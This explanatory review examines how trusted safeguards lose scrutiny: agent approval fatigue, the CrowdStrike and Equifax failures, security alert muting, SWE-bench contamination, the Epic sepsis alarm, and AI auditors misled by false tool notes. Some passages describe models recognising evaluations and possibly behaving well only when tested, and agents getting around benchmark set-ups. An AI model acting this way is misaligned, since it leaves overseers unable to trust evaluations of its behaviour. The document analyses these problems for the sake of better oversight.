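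Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of decline "approval fatigue". It may have little to do with trust in the agent, because people also get bored and are bad at spotting rare targets of any kind. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and Anthropic used the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check it had built. Still, 13.6% is so low that approving each action would offer much protection only if real users were several times more careful.

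This supports part of Anthropic's reading. If people were hardly reading the requests, turning them off removed little scrutiny. Users also seem to take some decisions more seriously than others, since they approve 97% of requests to take an action but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. The remaining worry is that users now depend more on judging the finished work, which the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did badly.

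### When people make a good system worse

In the same trial, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The human testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so asking a person to approve everything the check lets through would have added almost no protection. Someone still has to examine the automatic check, and giving that job to another AI may not solve the problem. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes how AI auditors can also defer too readily to their tools.

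Some researchers argue that human checks can do harm. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* attributes this to people overriding the AI when it is right, because they feel responsible for the decision, want to contribute something, and underestimate how accurate the AI is.

Recruiters with an AI that was right 85% of the time rejected about a quarter of its recommendations and ended up right 74% of the time. Recruiters with the nearly perfect AI still rejected about 15% of its recommendations, and almost every rejection was a mistake. Collins argues that the firm should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to make them pay attention.

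The pattern is common in other studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review that discusses their results, gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people with the AI 69% and people alone 55%.

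*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis designed to update itself as new studies appear, again found that people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The gap was 0.35 standard deviations in the comparisons that also tested the AI alone. People with AI still outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how humans can oversee AI, notes that Vaccaro and colleagues had found no overall loss in studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that the problem was going away.

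Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding people usually lowered accuracy when the AI was more accurate than the people, but that the combination did better than either alone when the people were more accurate. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong.

It also matters whether the person knows anything that the AI does not. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who adds the AI's evidence to their own before making a yes-or-no decision. Someone who weighed all the evidence correctly would do at least as well as they or the AI would alone. But people may give the AI too little weight, or count the same evidence twice because they don't realise that the AI is relying on facts they already considered. A person who trusts the AI fully and ignores this overlap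 can become less accurate as the AI improves, if they already have more than half of its evidence.

Kong and colleagues applied the model to 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two older AI systems. The help raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o, the stronger system, would have scored higher alone than people did with its help. This is the opposite of complacency, but it is compatible with the programming experiment. People have trouble telling when an AI is right, so they can trust it too little when it is right and too much when it is wrong.

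Human review can work well when people can verify the AI's answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing cases in which a court may rule against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers who used the assistant generally did better than unaided reviewers and the assistant alone, and they caught most of its mistakes.

Sending people only the hard cases does not ensure that they catch an AI model's errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's suggestions raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong. Participants adopted its wrong answers more often than not, so they added little on the questions where the model needed correcting.

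Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure for a safeguard, since it counts a trivial error the same as a disaster. A reviewer who wrongly rejects ten harmless actions but stops one that would have deleted a company's data may be well worth having. The reviewer's powers matter too. The recruiters could replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one, but a person who can only block actions that an automatic check has already approved cannot let through anything the check would have stopped. The drawbacks of adding this person are delay and false alarms, provided that nobody weakens the automatic check because a person reviews what it approves.

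Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three levels of effective oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the person and system together outperform either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues tested for the third and most demanding level. A plant or a hospital might still want someone who can take over when the system fails, even if that person makes routine decisions slightly worse.

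### Does supervision wear down skill?

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators lose their skills when automation does the work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly claim that long use of AI weakens the abilities supervisors need, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". This differs from complacency because a supervisor who has forgotten how to program can't regain the skill at once by paying attention again.

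In their position paper, Mitchell and colleagues draw their evidence from other people's research. They cite studies that link sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking and loss of skill, early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI, and programmers' reports of feeling distant from the code they review. Most of this evidence concerns people who use AI to do their work. It is relevant because many people who use agents also supervise them, but it does not show that supervising causes the loss. Someone who spends the day reading an agent's code closely might keep or even improve their skills.

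The programming experiment supports one part of the argument, that less skilled people catch fewer errors. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If heavy use of agents eroded programming skill, people would probably catch fewer errors, and experience with agents would not make up for it. One interviewed user said her coding skills were "getting rusty" because she generated everything with AI, but the experiment did not follow anyone long enough to measure such a decline.

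Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of good work, training could produce agents whose plans are easy to approve and hard to question. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the paper does not test it.

Their proposed remedies include having supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI and having them record their own view before they see the agent's. The first remedy resembles the manual turns in the engine-monitor experiments, but those experiments did not test whether people kept a skill over months.

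One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through a long series of actions, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The first point is convincing, but the programming experiment gives some reason to think people can learn. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51% in the second. They did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks. Participants also received quick feedback on the errors they had missed, which supervisors seldom get at work.

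## What happens in security operations when a control is trusted?

People who defend computer networks seldom get quick feedback on the errors they miss either. An intrusion can go unnoticed for months, so safeguards, which practitioners call controls, can build up long clean records whether or not they work. In at least one major failure, a company cited such a record among its reasons for releasing an update without further testing, though neglect or distrust better explains other failures.

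### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's security software includes a sensor that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor. New versions went through extensive testing and then a staged release, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Smaller updates, which told the existing sensor what new behaviour to look for, went out faster and without a staged release.

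On 28 February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new template for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. A template defines the fields that small later updates fill in. The template passed a stress test on 5 March, and the company released the first update based on it the same day. Three more followed between 8 and 24 April, and all four worked as expected.

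At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released two configuration updates for its security software. An automatic check, the Content Validator, had passed both, but one contained a fault that crashed Windows machines that received it. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update 78 minutes later.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why nobody had found the problem earlier. The template defined 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. In the stress test, the developers' 12 automated test cases and the first four updates, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never needed a 21st value. One of the July updates gave the field something specific to match. The sensor then tried to read a 21st value, ran past the end of its list in memory and crashed Windows. The Content Validator missed the fault because it was written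 to expect 21 values.

The stress test and the four successful releases therefore provided no evidence about the part that failed. Ten more releases with a wildcard in the last field would have lengthened the record but added no evidence about that part.

CrowdStrike said it released the July updates based on the March testing, the earlier successful releases and "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator". Attributing a lapse to a good reputation needs this kind of testimony, in which the company itself gives the past record as its reason.

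The statement needs some care because CrowdStrike published it five days after the outage, when a good track record was a more flattering explanation than haste. These updates were meant to let the company respond quickly to new threats, so speed may have mattered as much as trust. The track record seems to have justified a light procedure, but there is no sign that it weakened a stricter one, since neither document describes a time when CrowdStrike tested every small update and then stopped.

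Afterwards, CrowdStrike made its releases depend less on past success. The company says it now tests every new update, even if the template has already passed its own tests. Updates go first to a small group of machines and then to larger and larger groups, and customers can choose when and where to receive them. New automated tests put a specific value in every field of every template. The company also fixed the sensor, planned more checks in the Content Validator, hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code, and began an independent review of its quality process.

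The staged release is probably the most valuable change, because no one has to guess where the next fault will be. Had the July update gone first to a small group of machines, their crashes would have stopped it early. But the problems CrowdStrike gives as examples for the stages to catch are crashes, surges of false alarms and poor performance, all of which people notice. An update that left the sensor unable to detect some attack could pass through every stage without anyone complaining.

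### The blind device at Equifax

Between May and July 2017, attackers copied personal information about at least 145.5 million people from Equifax, one of the three large American companies that compile people's credit histories. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how they went unnoticed for about 76 days. Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for malicious activity, but the digital certificate it needed to inspect encrypted traffic had expired. The attackers ran about 9,000 database queries and removed the results in small amounts over encrypted connections, which passed through uninspected.

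An administrator found the problem during a routine check on 29 July and replaced the certificate. Once inspection resumed, the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion. The device could apparently have helped earlier, but it had failed without alerting anyone. A planted test, such as a harmless imitation attack sent over an encrypted connection, would have revealed the failure.

Official accounts disagree about how long the device was blind. GAO puts the expiry about 10 months before the breach. *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee's summary of an investigation by its Republican staff, gives 19 months. Part of the difference is that GAO counts back from the breach, while the staff report, in a passage quoted in IT World Canada's *Congress report*, counts back from its discovery. But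 the attackers began taking data only two and a half months before Equifax discovered them, so the different reference points leave more than six months unexplained.

GAO relied largely on Equifax's officials and documents and did not independently assess the company's controls. The committee's staff reviewed over 122,000 pages of documents and interviewed former employees, which is some reason to prefer its longer figure. On either account, the device was unable to inspect encrypted traffic throughout the attack.

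The staff report blamed a "culture of cyber security complacency". But these accounts offer no evidence that people checked the device less because it had worked well, and general neglect explains the failures more easily than trust does. Equifax had let over 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains, which one device's good reputation can't explain. The company had also sent out a warning about the software flaw that the attackers later exploited, but the mailing list was out of date, so the people responsible for fixing the flaw never received it. A network scan then missed the flaw.

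### Why analysts mute alerts

Many organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches their networks for attacks, or pay another company to do this. The team's tools compare network traffic and computer logs with thousands of rules, each describing a pattern that may indicate an attack. When something matches a rule, the tool produces an alert, and an analyst decides whether the threat is real.

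Most security alerts are not trusted. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres. They found that many supposed false alarms were what one interviewee called "benign triggers", in which the rule correctly matches its pattern but the activity is legitimate. The figure in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measurement. One analyst's customer sold a product called a drop table, presumably a fold-down side table. Those words are also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The analyst thought the rule was poor but did not feel able to turn it off.

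In the survey, 14 of the 20 practitioners agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and two disagreed. Only five agreed that the tools frequently missed attacks, while six disagreed and nine were neutral. Analysts have to deal with every false alarm, but they learn of a miss only if something else reveals it, so neutral may have been the most sensible answer about misses.

For *Alert Alchemy* (2023), Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues interviewed 17 people at nine organisations who write or manage rules for monitoring networks. These people can make a noisy rule more specific, limit how often it produces an alert, or switch it off. They can often only switch off a rule from an outside supplier, because the supplier's next update would undo their edits. They tolerate more noise when the threat is severe. One said his team would accept a rule that was wrong half the time if it caught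 a serious attack early.

Muting alerts can be the responsible choice, because switching off one rule may keep the others working. One supplier introduced a rule that flagged all use of an outdated file-sharing protocol, which many companies still used legitimately. The resulting alerts overwhelmed one of the centres. Interviewees explained that too many alerts can also stop the database behind the monitoring system from responding, which leaves analysts unable to monitor anything else.

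People judge rules mainly by the alerts they raise rather than the attacks they miss. All 17 people Vermeer and colleagues interviewed cared about the number of alerts and 16 about false alarms, but only three named missed attacks as a main concern. One of these three worked on incident response, which handles missed attacks. The study found "barely any feedback loop" for misses.

At one organisation, developers try out new rules on the traffic of several large customers. If a rule produces few or no alerts, they assume it is probably well written and put it into use. They rely on this test because the detection rate is hard to measure when a relevant attack may not occur during the trial. But a rule that could never detect anything would also pass, and would go into use with a good reputation and no evidence that it works.

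Distrusting a control can also be damaging. In 2013, attackers stole customers' card data from the retailer Target, which had installed a $1.6 million malware detector a few months earlier. The detector raised an alarm, and a team in Bangalore passed it to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did not act. Target's staff had also disabled a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues note that most security operations centres avoid automatic responses because false alarms could disrupt the business. They also suggest that Target's staff may have been sceptical of the alarm. If so, greater trust in the detector might have helped.

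### Exempting trusted software

When a security team switches off a noisy rule because it has a low opinion of the rule, it loses that kind of warning for every program. If the team exempts a program because it trusts that program, the rule keeps running, but the team no longer sees the warnings that program would set off.

A single edit to a detection rule can involve both false alarms and trust. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) traces the history of a rule that looks for attackers using the command tool PowerShell to move between Windows computers. After leaving the rule unchanged for ten quarters, its maintainers exempted processes in the folder of a program that companies use to install software on their machines. They did this because the program kept causing false alarms, but they found the exemption acceptable only because they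 trusted the program.

Such an exemption is reasonable as long as the program deserves that trust. But an attacker who took control of the program could use the exemption too, and a tool that installs software across a company would be a valuable target. The gap is also easy to overlook because the rule still produces alerts about other programs and so appears to work, whereas a disabled rule would be listed as disabled. To find the gap, someone has to read the exemption or run a planted test from inside the exempt folder.

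Reducing false alarms would make analysts less eager to add exemptions, but it would not remove the old ones. Those need a separate review, because the exempted program, or the company that makes it, may have changed since someone decided to trust it.

### Rules that stop working

A rule can also stop working without anyone deciding to mute it. When a company changes its monitoring platform, for example, its staff may have to translate hundreds of rules into another format. *ARuleCon* (2026) describes differences in how platforms standardise logs, group events in time and order their calculations. A translated rule can therefore have the same purpose as the original but detect different things.

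Ordinary editing also causes mistakes. Long and Evans describe a rule that should flag one user of Amazon's cloud service creating an access key for another, which can indicate stolen credentials. In 2022, an editor accidentally reversed the condition, so the rule looked for users creating keys for themselves. In July 2024, an edit introduced a stray word, which the maintainers removed in the next revision. Analysts would probably notice the reversed rule because it would flag ordinary activity. The stray word was harder to notice because the rule would then match only events that also contained that word, and it might stop producing alerts.

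Maintainers corrected both mistakes, and the wider record does not suggest that they forget old rules altogether. Long and Evans examined 6,859 rule histories from two public collections, Sigma and Splunk Security Content, up to April 2026. The table covers rules with at least three years of history.

| | Sigma | Splunk Security Content |
|---|---|---|
| Detection logic never changed | 32.8% | 37.7% |
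| Changed more than two years after creation | 30.1% | 32.1% |

About a third of the rules had never changed, but nearly as many had changed when they were more than two years old. An unchanged rule may be neglected, or it may still be correct. Someone may have tested it and found nothing to fix, which an edit history would not show. The rules come from public collections, and companies may treat their own copies differently.

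A detection rule's age is a poor guide to whether it works. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of a working security operations centre, found that a rule last updated in 2014 still helped detect incidents while causing hardly any work. Rules no more than a week old helped detect 7 of the study's 42 incidents, and in four of those no other rule contributed.

Analysts also can't tell much from a lack of alerts, since most network rules never produce one. In an earlier study of such rules, Vermeer and van Eeten found that developers never modify most of them and delete only a few, apart from occasional purges. The work of reviewing rules may explain this better than trust does, since someone has to assess each old rule individually and a commercial collection can contain tens of thousands. In the later interviews, organisations with small, custom-made collections were more willing to remove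 rules they no longer needed, while others kept old rules for severe threats just in case.

None of this shows how often detection rules that once worked stop producing alerts inside a company. To find out, researchers would have to run known attacks against live systems and count the rules that fail to produce an alert. Companies that sell this kind of testing have an interest in reporting a high failure rate, so their figures need independent support.

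### When the filter lets an email through

Email filters catch many phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving away information or opening something harmful. The recipient is the last safeguard against the rest, sometimes helped by an automatic warning or advice.

Security advice can mislead people when it is wrong. In *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, Saka, Vakali and colleagues (2025) asked 489 people to judge emails before and after receiving guidance. Some received generic advice, some perfectly accurate advice about each email, and some realistic advice that was occasionally wrong. Specific advice helped more than generic advice, but inaccuracies could lower people's ability to detect phishing. This resembles automation bias, though we can't tell from the comparison whether people followed the bad advice because the aid had been right earlier.

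How people learn about an aid's reliability may also matter. In most experiments they find out by using it, whereas at work a colleague or supplier may tell them. Security staff often know a product mainly by reputation when they decide how closely to check it. In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues planned to compare the two ways of learning, using phishing warnings of differing reliability. They planned to measure how much people said they trusted the warnings, how often they obeyed them and how good their decisions were. The abstract gives the design but no results.

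A good filter creates another difficulty by making attacks rare. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people a simulated clerical job handling 300 emails, some of which contained sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell more and more steeply as they became rarer. The more attacks a filter removes, the worse people become at catching the rest, which Sawyer and Hancock call the "prevalence paradox". They also raise the possibility of deliberately inducing this state in an opponent.

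The experiment varied how common attacks were, not the filter's track record, so it supports the low-prevalence explanation of missed failures better than the one based on trust. It also doesn't justify using a worse filter. At the 20% rate, a person receives 60 attacks in 300 emails, and six succeed even if the person catches nine out of ten. At the 1% rate, there are only three attacks, so the person would be better off even if they missed every one.

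The attacks that get past a control may also be the most dangerous. Saka and colleagues point out that phishing emails that get past filters are usually sophisticated, so people may have little practice at recognising the attacks that are hardest to spot.

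## What happens to trusted evaluations and monitors in machine learning?

An evaluation of an AI model can stop working without the kind of careless edit that can break a detection rule, because the models it measures keep changing. It keeps its name and still produces scores, so developers may go on trusting it. This happened to a well-known programming test. A widely used hospital alarm, by contrast, seems never to have worked as well in practice as its reported accuracy suggested. Trust may have delayed the checks in both cases, but the effort and expense of checking explain the delay at least as well.

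### How a good evaluation goes bad

Developers often compare their models on a shared evaluation, called a benchmark. If they publish the questions, the answers can end up in later models' training data. Developers can easily mistake the resulting higher scores for progress, because they expect newer models to do better.

A benchmark also stops distinguishing the leading models once they pass nearly every question, and faulty questions may then account for most of the remaining failures.

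Models may also recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 wrote "Hidden tests will check new behavior" in its reasoning during a programming task. Recognising a test does little harm when the test measures skill, because knowing about the grading can't make a model more capable. It matters much more when the test measures a tendency, such as whether a model deceives its users. A model that behaved well only when it recognised the test would score well, and its developers would learn little about how it behaves in use.

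A monitor can become less reliable when its inputs change. Suppose a company tunes a monitor on conversations and later uses it on agents that run commands on a computer. The monitor will keep running, but it may no longer detect the harmful cases.

Many evaluations use a language model to grade the answers, and the grader can change too. If developers call it by a name without a date, the supplier can switch that name to a different model. *Trusting the Tool* used dated versions where suppliers offered them, partly for this reason. A more lenient grader would raise the scores, and developers might credit the improvement to the model they were testing.

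### The test that people had verified

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, gives a model real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code as it was before each repair. The model has to write a fix, and hidden tests taken from the original repair check whether it works. Many of these tests turned out to be unfair. One required a warning message that the bug report never mentioned, worded exactly as in the original repair.

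OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to remove such tasks. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three reported a serious fault. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that this eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and that 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original.

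The benchmark became a standard measure in announcements of new models. OpenAI also used it as one of several evaluations to track whether its models were reaching "Medium" risk for autonomy under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. For that purpose, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it may make a capable model look harmless.

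In the launch announcement, OpenAI warned that large models had probably seen some of the tasks in training, because the tasks came from public code.

### What the 2026 audit found

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It had audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of them ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

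OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the audited tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix need not have. For example, one set of tests called a function by a name that the task description never gave. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not part of the described task. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

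Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If passing them required inside information, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. But some models did have inside information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included information recalled from release notes that named a setting the tests required.

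To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID number. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, so a second model checked whether it had done so in the strongest cases.

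OpenAI did not say how many tasks had leaked. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports a different test, in which experts showed a model each bug report piece by piece and checked whether it produced details they had not yet revealed. Every model did so for more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled the fix or the tests for more than 18%. The larger figure may include some good guesses by models that know these projects well, but guessing is less likely to explain the smaller one.

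Even when we know that a model has seen an answer, we don't know how much its score rose as a result. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), Liang and colleagues reported in 2025 that models could name the right file to edit for up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with up to 53% of tasks from elsewhere. But reviewers had picked the Verified tasks for their clear descriptions, which might also make the file easier to guess. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) raises this objection, and its own checks found "broad susceptibility but fewer confirmed incidents".

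Leaked answers raise scores and unfair tests lower them, so the two faults can partly cancel out. A plausible overall score is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark is sound.

### Eighteen months

The unfair tests had been in the benchmark since its release in August 2024, 18 months before OpenAI reported them. Two months after the release, *SWE-Bench+* (2024) had already reported on the fixes that a GPT-4-based agent had produced. In 37 tasks, the bug report or the discussion below it contained the solution. Another 12.5% of the accepted fixes were wrong and 9.8% were incomplete. Without the suspicious fixes, the agent's score fell from 22.4% to 10.0%.

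OpenAI's audit could not have found these wrong fixes because it covered tasks that o3 often failed. It could show that tests rejected good solutions, but not that they accepted bad ones. Similarly, a review of only flagged cases cannot find the cases that were missed.

OpenAI says it began to question the benchmark when progress slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. This timing fits the claim that people examine a safeguard less while it seems to be working, but waiting was also partly sensible. The 82 faulty tasks could explain at most a quarter of GPT-4o's failures when it failed two thirds of the tasks, but up to 86% of the failures at a score of 80.9%.

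The delay is better explained by the work that checking required than by lack of access, since anyone could download the tasks, the tests and the 2024 reviewers' notes. The first review required about 5,100 judgments, and the audit required at least 828 more from engineers who had to understand unfamiliar code. Trust may also have contributed, because OpenAI had announced that reviewers had "verified" the tasks to be "non-problematic", and a user who read that had little reason to repeat the work. But this is an inference from the benchmark's name and reception, since nobody at OpenAI gave its good reputation as a reason for not checking sooner.

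### A replacement with the same problem

OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, after its search for leaks found fewer and milder cases there. The announcement does not describe a comparable review of the new benchmark's tests.

Eight months later, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reported that its developers had repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. Some tasks could grade solutions incorrectly, and agents could get around the evaluation's set-up. Not all 480 tasks necessarily produced wrong grades, since part of the work was to make the tests harder to cheat. But developers who had switched to the recommended benchmark had been using one in which about two thirds of the tasks were later repaired or retired.

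The new version runs every fix in a clean copy of the environment, so an agent can't pass by tampering with its surroundings. The new version can't prevent memorisation, because the original repairs are older than the models. The leading systems also solve almost every task already, and only a harder subset still separates them.

Some checks are easy enough to repeat whenever someone uses a benchmark. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the suspicious tasks out of its headline scores. *SWE Atlas*, which introduces another programming benchmark, compared successful solutions with the official ones. On a set of test-writing tasks, two leading models had similarity scores of 0.16 or less, where an exact copy would score close to 1. A model that remembered only the idea behind a solution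 would still pass this check.

*Cross-Context Verification* proposes giving a model the same task in several separate sessions. A model that has memorised the answer should repeat it, whereas one that works it out should give varying answers. But the answers may also match because a bug has only one obvious fix.

In the longer term, OpenAI plans to have experts write tests in private. This should reduce leaks, but outsiders found the first faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read it. A company that keeps its tests private has to find such faults itself or give outsiders access to them.

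### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. In 2018, the health records company Epic Systems released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

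Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from late 2018 and 2019. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), they reported an AUROC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these, a detection rate of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. It identified a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time in only 183 cases.

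Much of the gap came from definitions. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had counted it as starting when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team ignored any alert that came after a clinician had acted. The senior researcher, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model's good reputation therefore came from a test that did not measure what doctors needed to know, rather than from accuracy it later lost.

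The original model also treated antibiotic orders as a warning sign, but doctors who order antibiotics usually already suspect an infection. A later study of 77,000 patients suggested that the model was partly picking up these suspicions (University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024)). An alarm can look accurate in the records but be of little use if it sounds after the doctor has noticed the problem.

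### What hospitals did next

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 visits to four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

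To catch 60% of sepsis cases, however, one site had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. If the first site had used 37, it would have missed many more cases. Even at these thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis, so most alerts were false.

In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model, four years after the critical study and almost three after the new version came out. Some may have had good reasons, since performance differed between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) found that the original's AUROC averaged 0.65 across 11 sites, ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Not all of Epic's figures were too high. Its tool for predicting patient deterioration averaged 0.79, close to the 0.80 Epic had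 reported.

Once a hospital uses such an alarm, its accuracy becomes harder to check. Doctors who see an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and researchers then use those orders to decide who had sepsis, which makes the alarm look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues think this effect was small in their study, because sepsis rates did not change when the new version arrived. Their definition of sepsis also includes only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so a patient missed by both the alarm and the doctors counted as not having sepsis.

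### Why so few hospitals checked

A study in *Health Affairs* found that 61% of American hospitals using predictive models had evaluated the models' accuracy and 44% had looked for bias, the University of Minnesota reports. Hospitals that had built their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that used the ones in their records software. Hospitals with higher profit margins also tested more often, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

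Trust in the supplier could explain why hospitals test purchased tools less than home-made ones, but so could resources. A hospital that can build a model also has the staff to test one, and the link with profit margins suggests that money matters.

Lack of access to the model's inner workings was part of the problem. Singh complained that it is hard to know how far to trust a supplier's confidential information sheet (ContagionLive's *Evaluation of sepsis prediction tool raises questions about proprietary tools*). But a hospital could test the model without seeing inside it. The Michigan researchers compared the scores already in their records with what happened to the patients, and any hospital using the model could have done the same if it had skilled staff to spare. Cost and expertise therefore explain the missing local checks better than secrecy does. Trust in a large supplier may have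 made the checks seem less urgent, but the surveys didn't measure that trust.

Hospitals now seem to be checking their predictive models more. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that the share evaluating the accuracy of all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% in a year. This suggests that familiarity does not always reduce scrutiny. But only 58% monitored all or most of their models after putting them into use, when changes in patients or medical practice would appear. These figures are self-reported, and about half of the hospitals invited did not respond.

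### AI auditors that believe their tools

AI may be able to do checks that take people too much effort. *Trusting the Tool*, published in October 2026, tested whether language models check another safeguard's output. The experiment used 916 pairs of functions written in C and C++. One function in each pair had a security flaw, and the other was the repaired version. An auditing model had to decide whether each function was safe. Eleven model configurations from four suppliers carried out 16,572 audits in total.

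The auditors usually also received an analysis tool's notes, which listed risky operations and any checks that protected them. In some audits, the researchers replaced true notes with false ones about the same operations. A false assurance described a check that did not exist, and a false alarm described a real check as missing or not working. An auditor could detect either by reading the code.

In the main comparison, the model deepseek-chat caught 75% of the flawed functions with true notes but 64% with false assurances. The researchers then tested seven new models, and false assurances lowered the scores of four of them by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy. On repaired functions, deepseek-chat did better with false alarms (79% correct instead of 67%) because the alarm drew its attention to the right line, where it found the check.

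Giving two of the models all of the tool's true notes raised their accuracy by only two percentage points. A pipeline that includes such a tool may therefore gain little from it and still inherit its mistakes.

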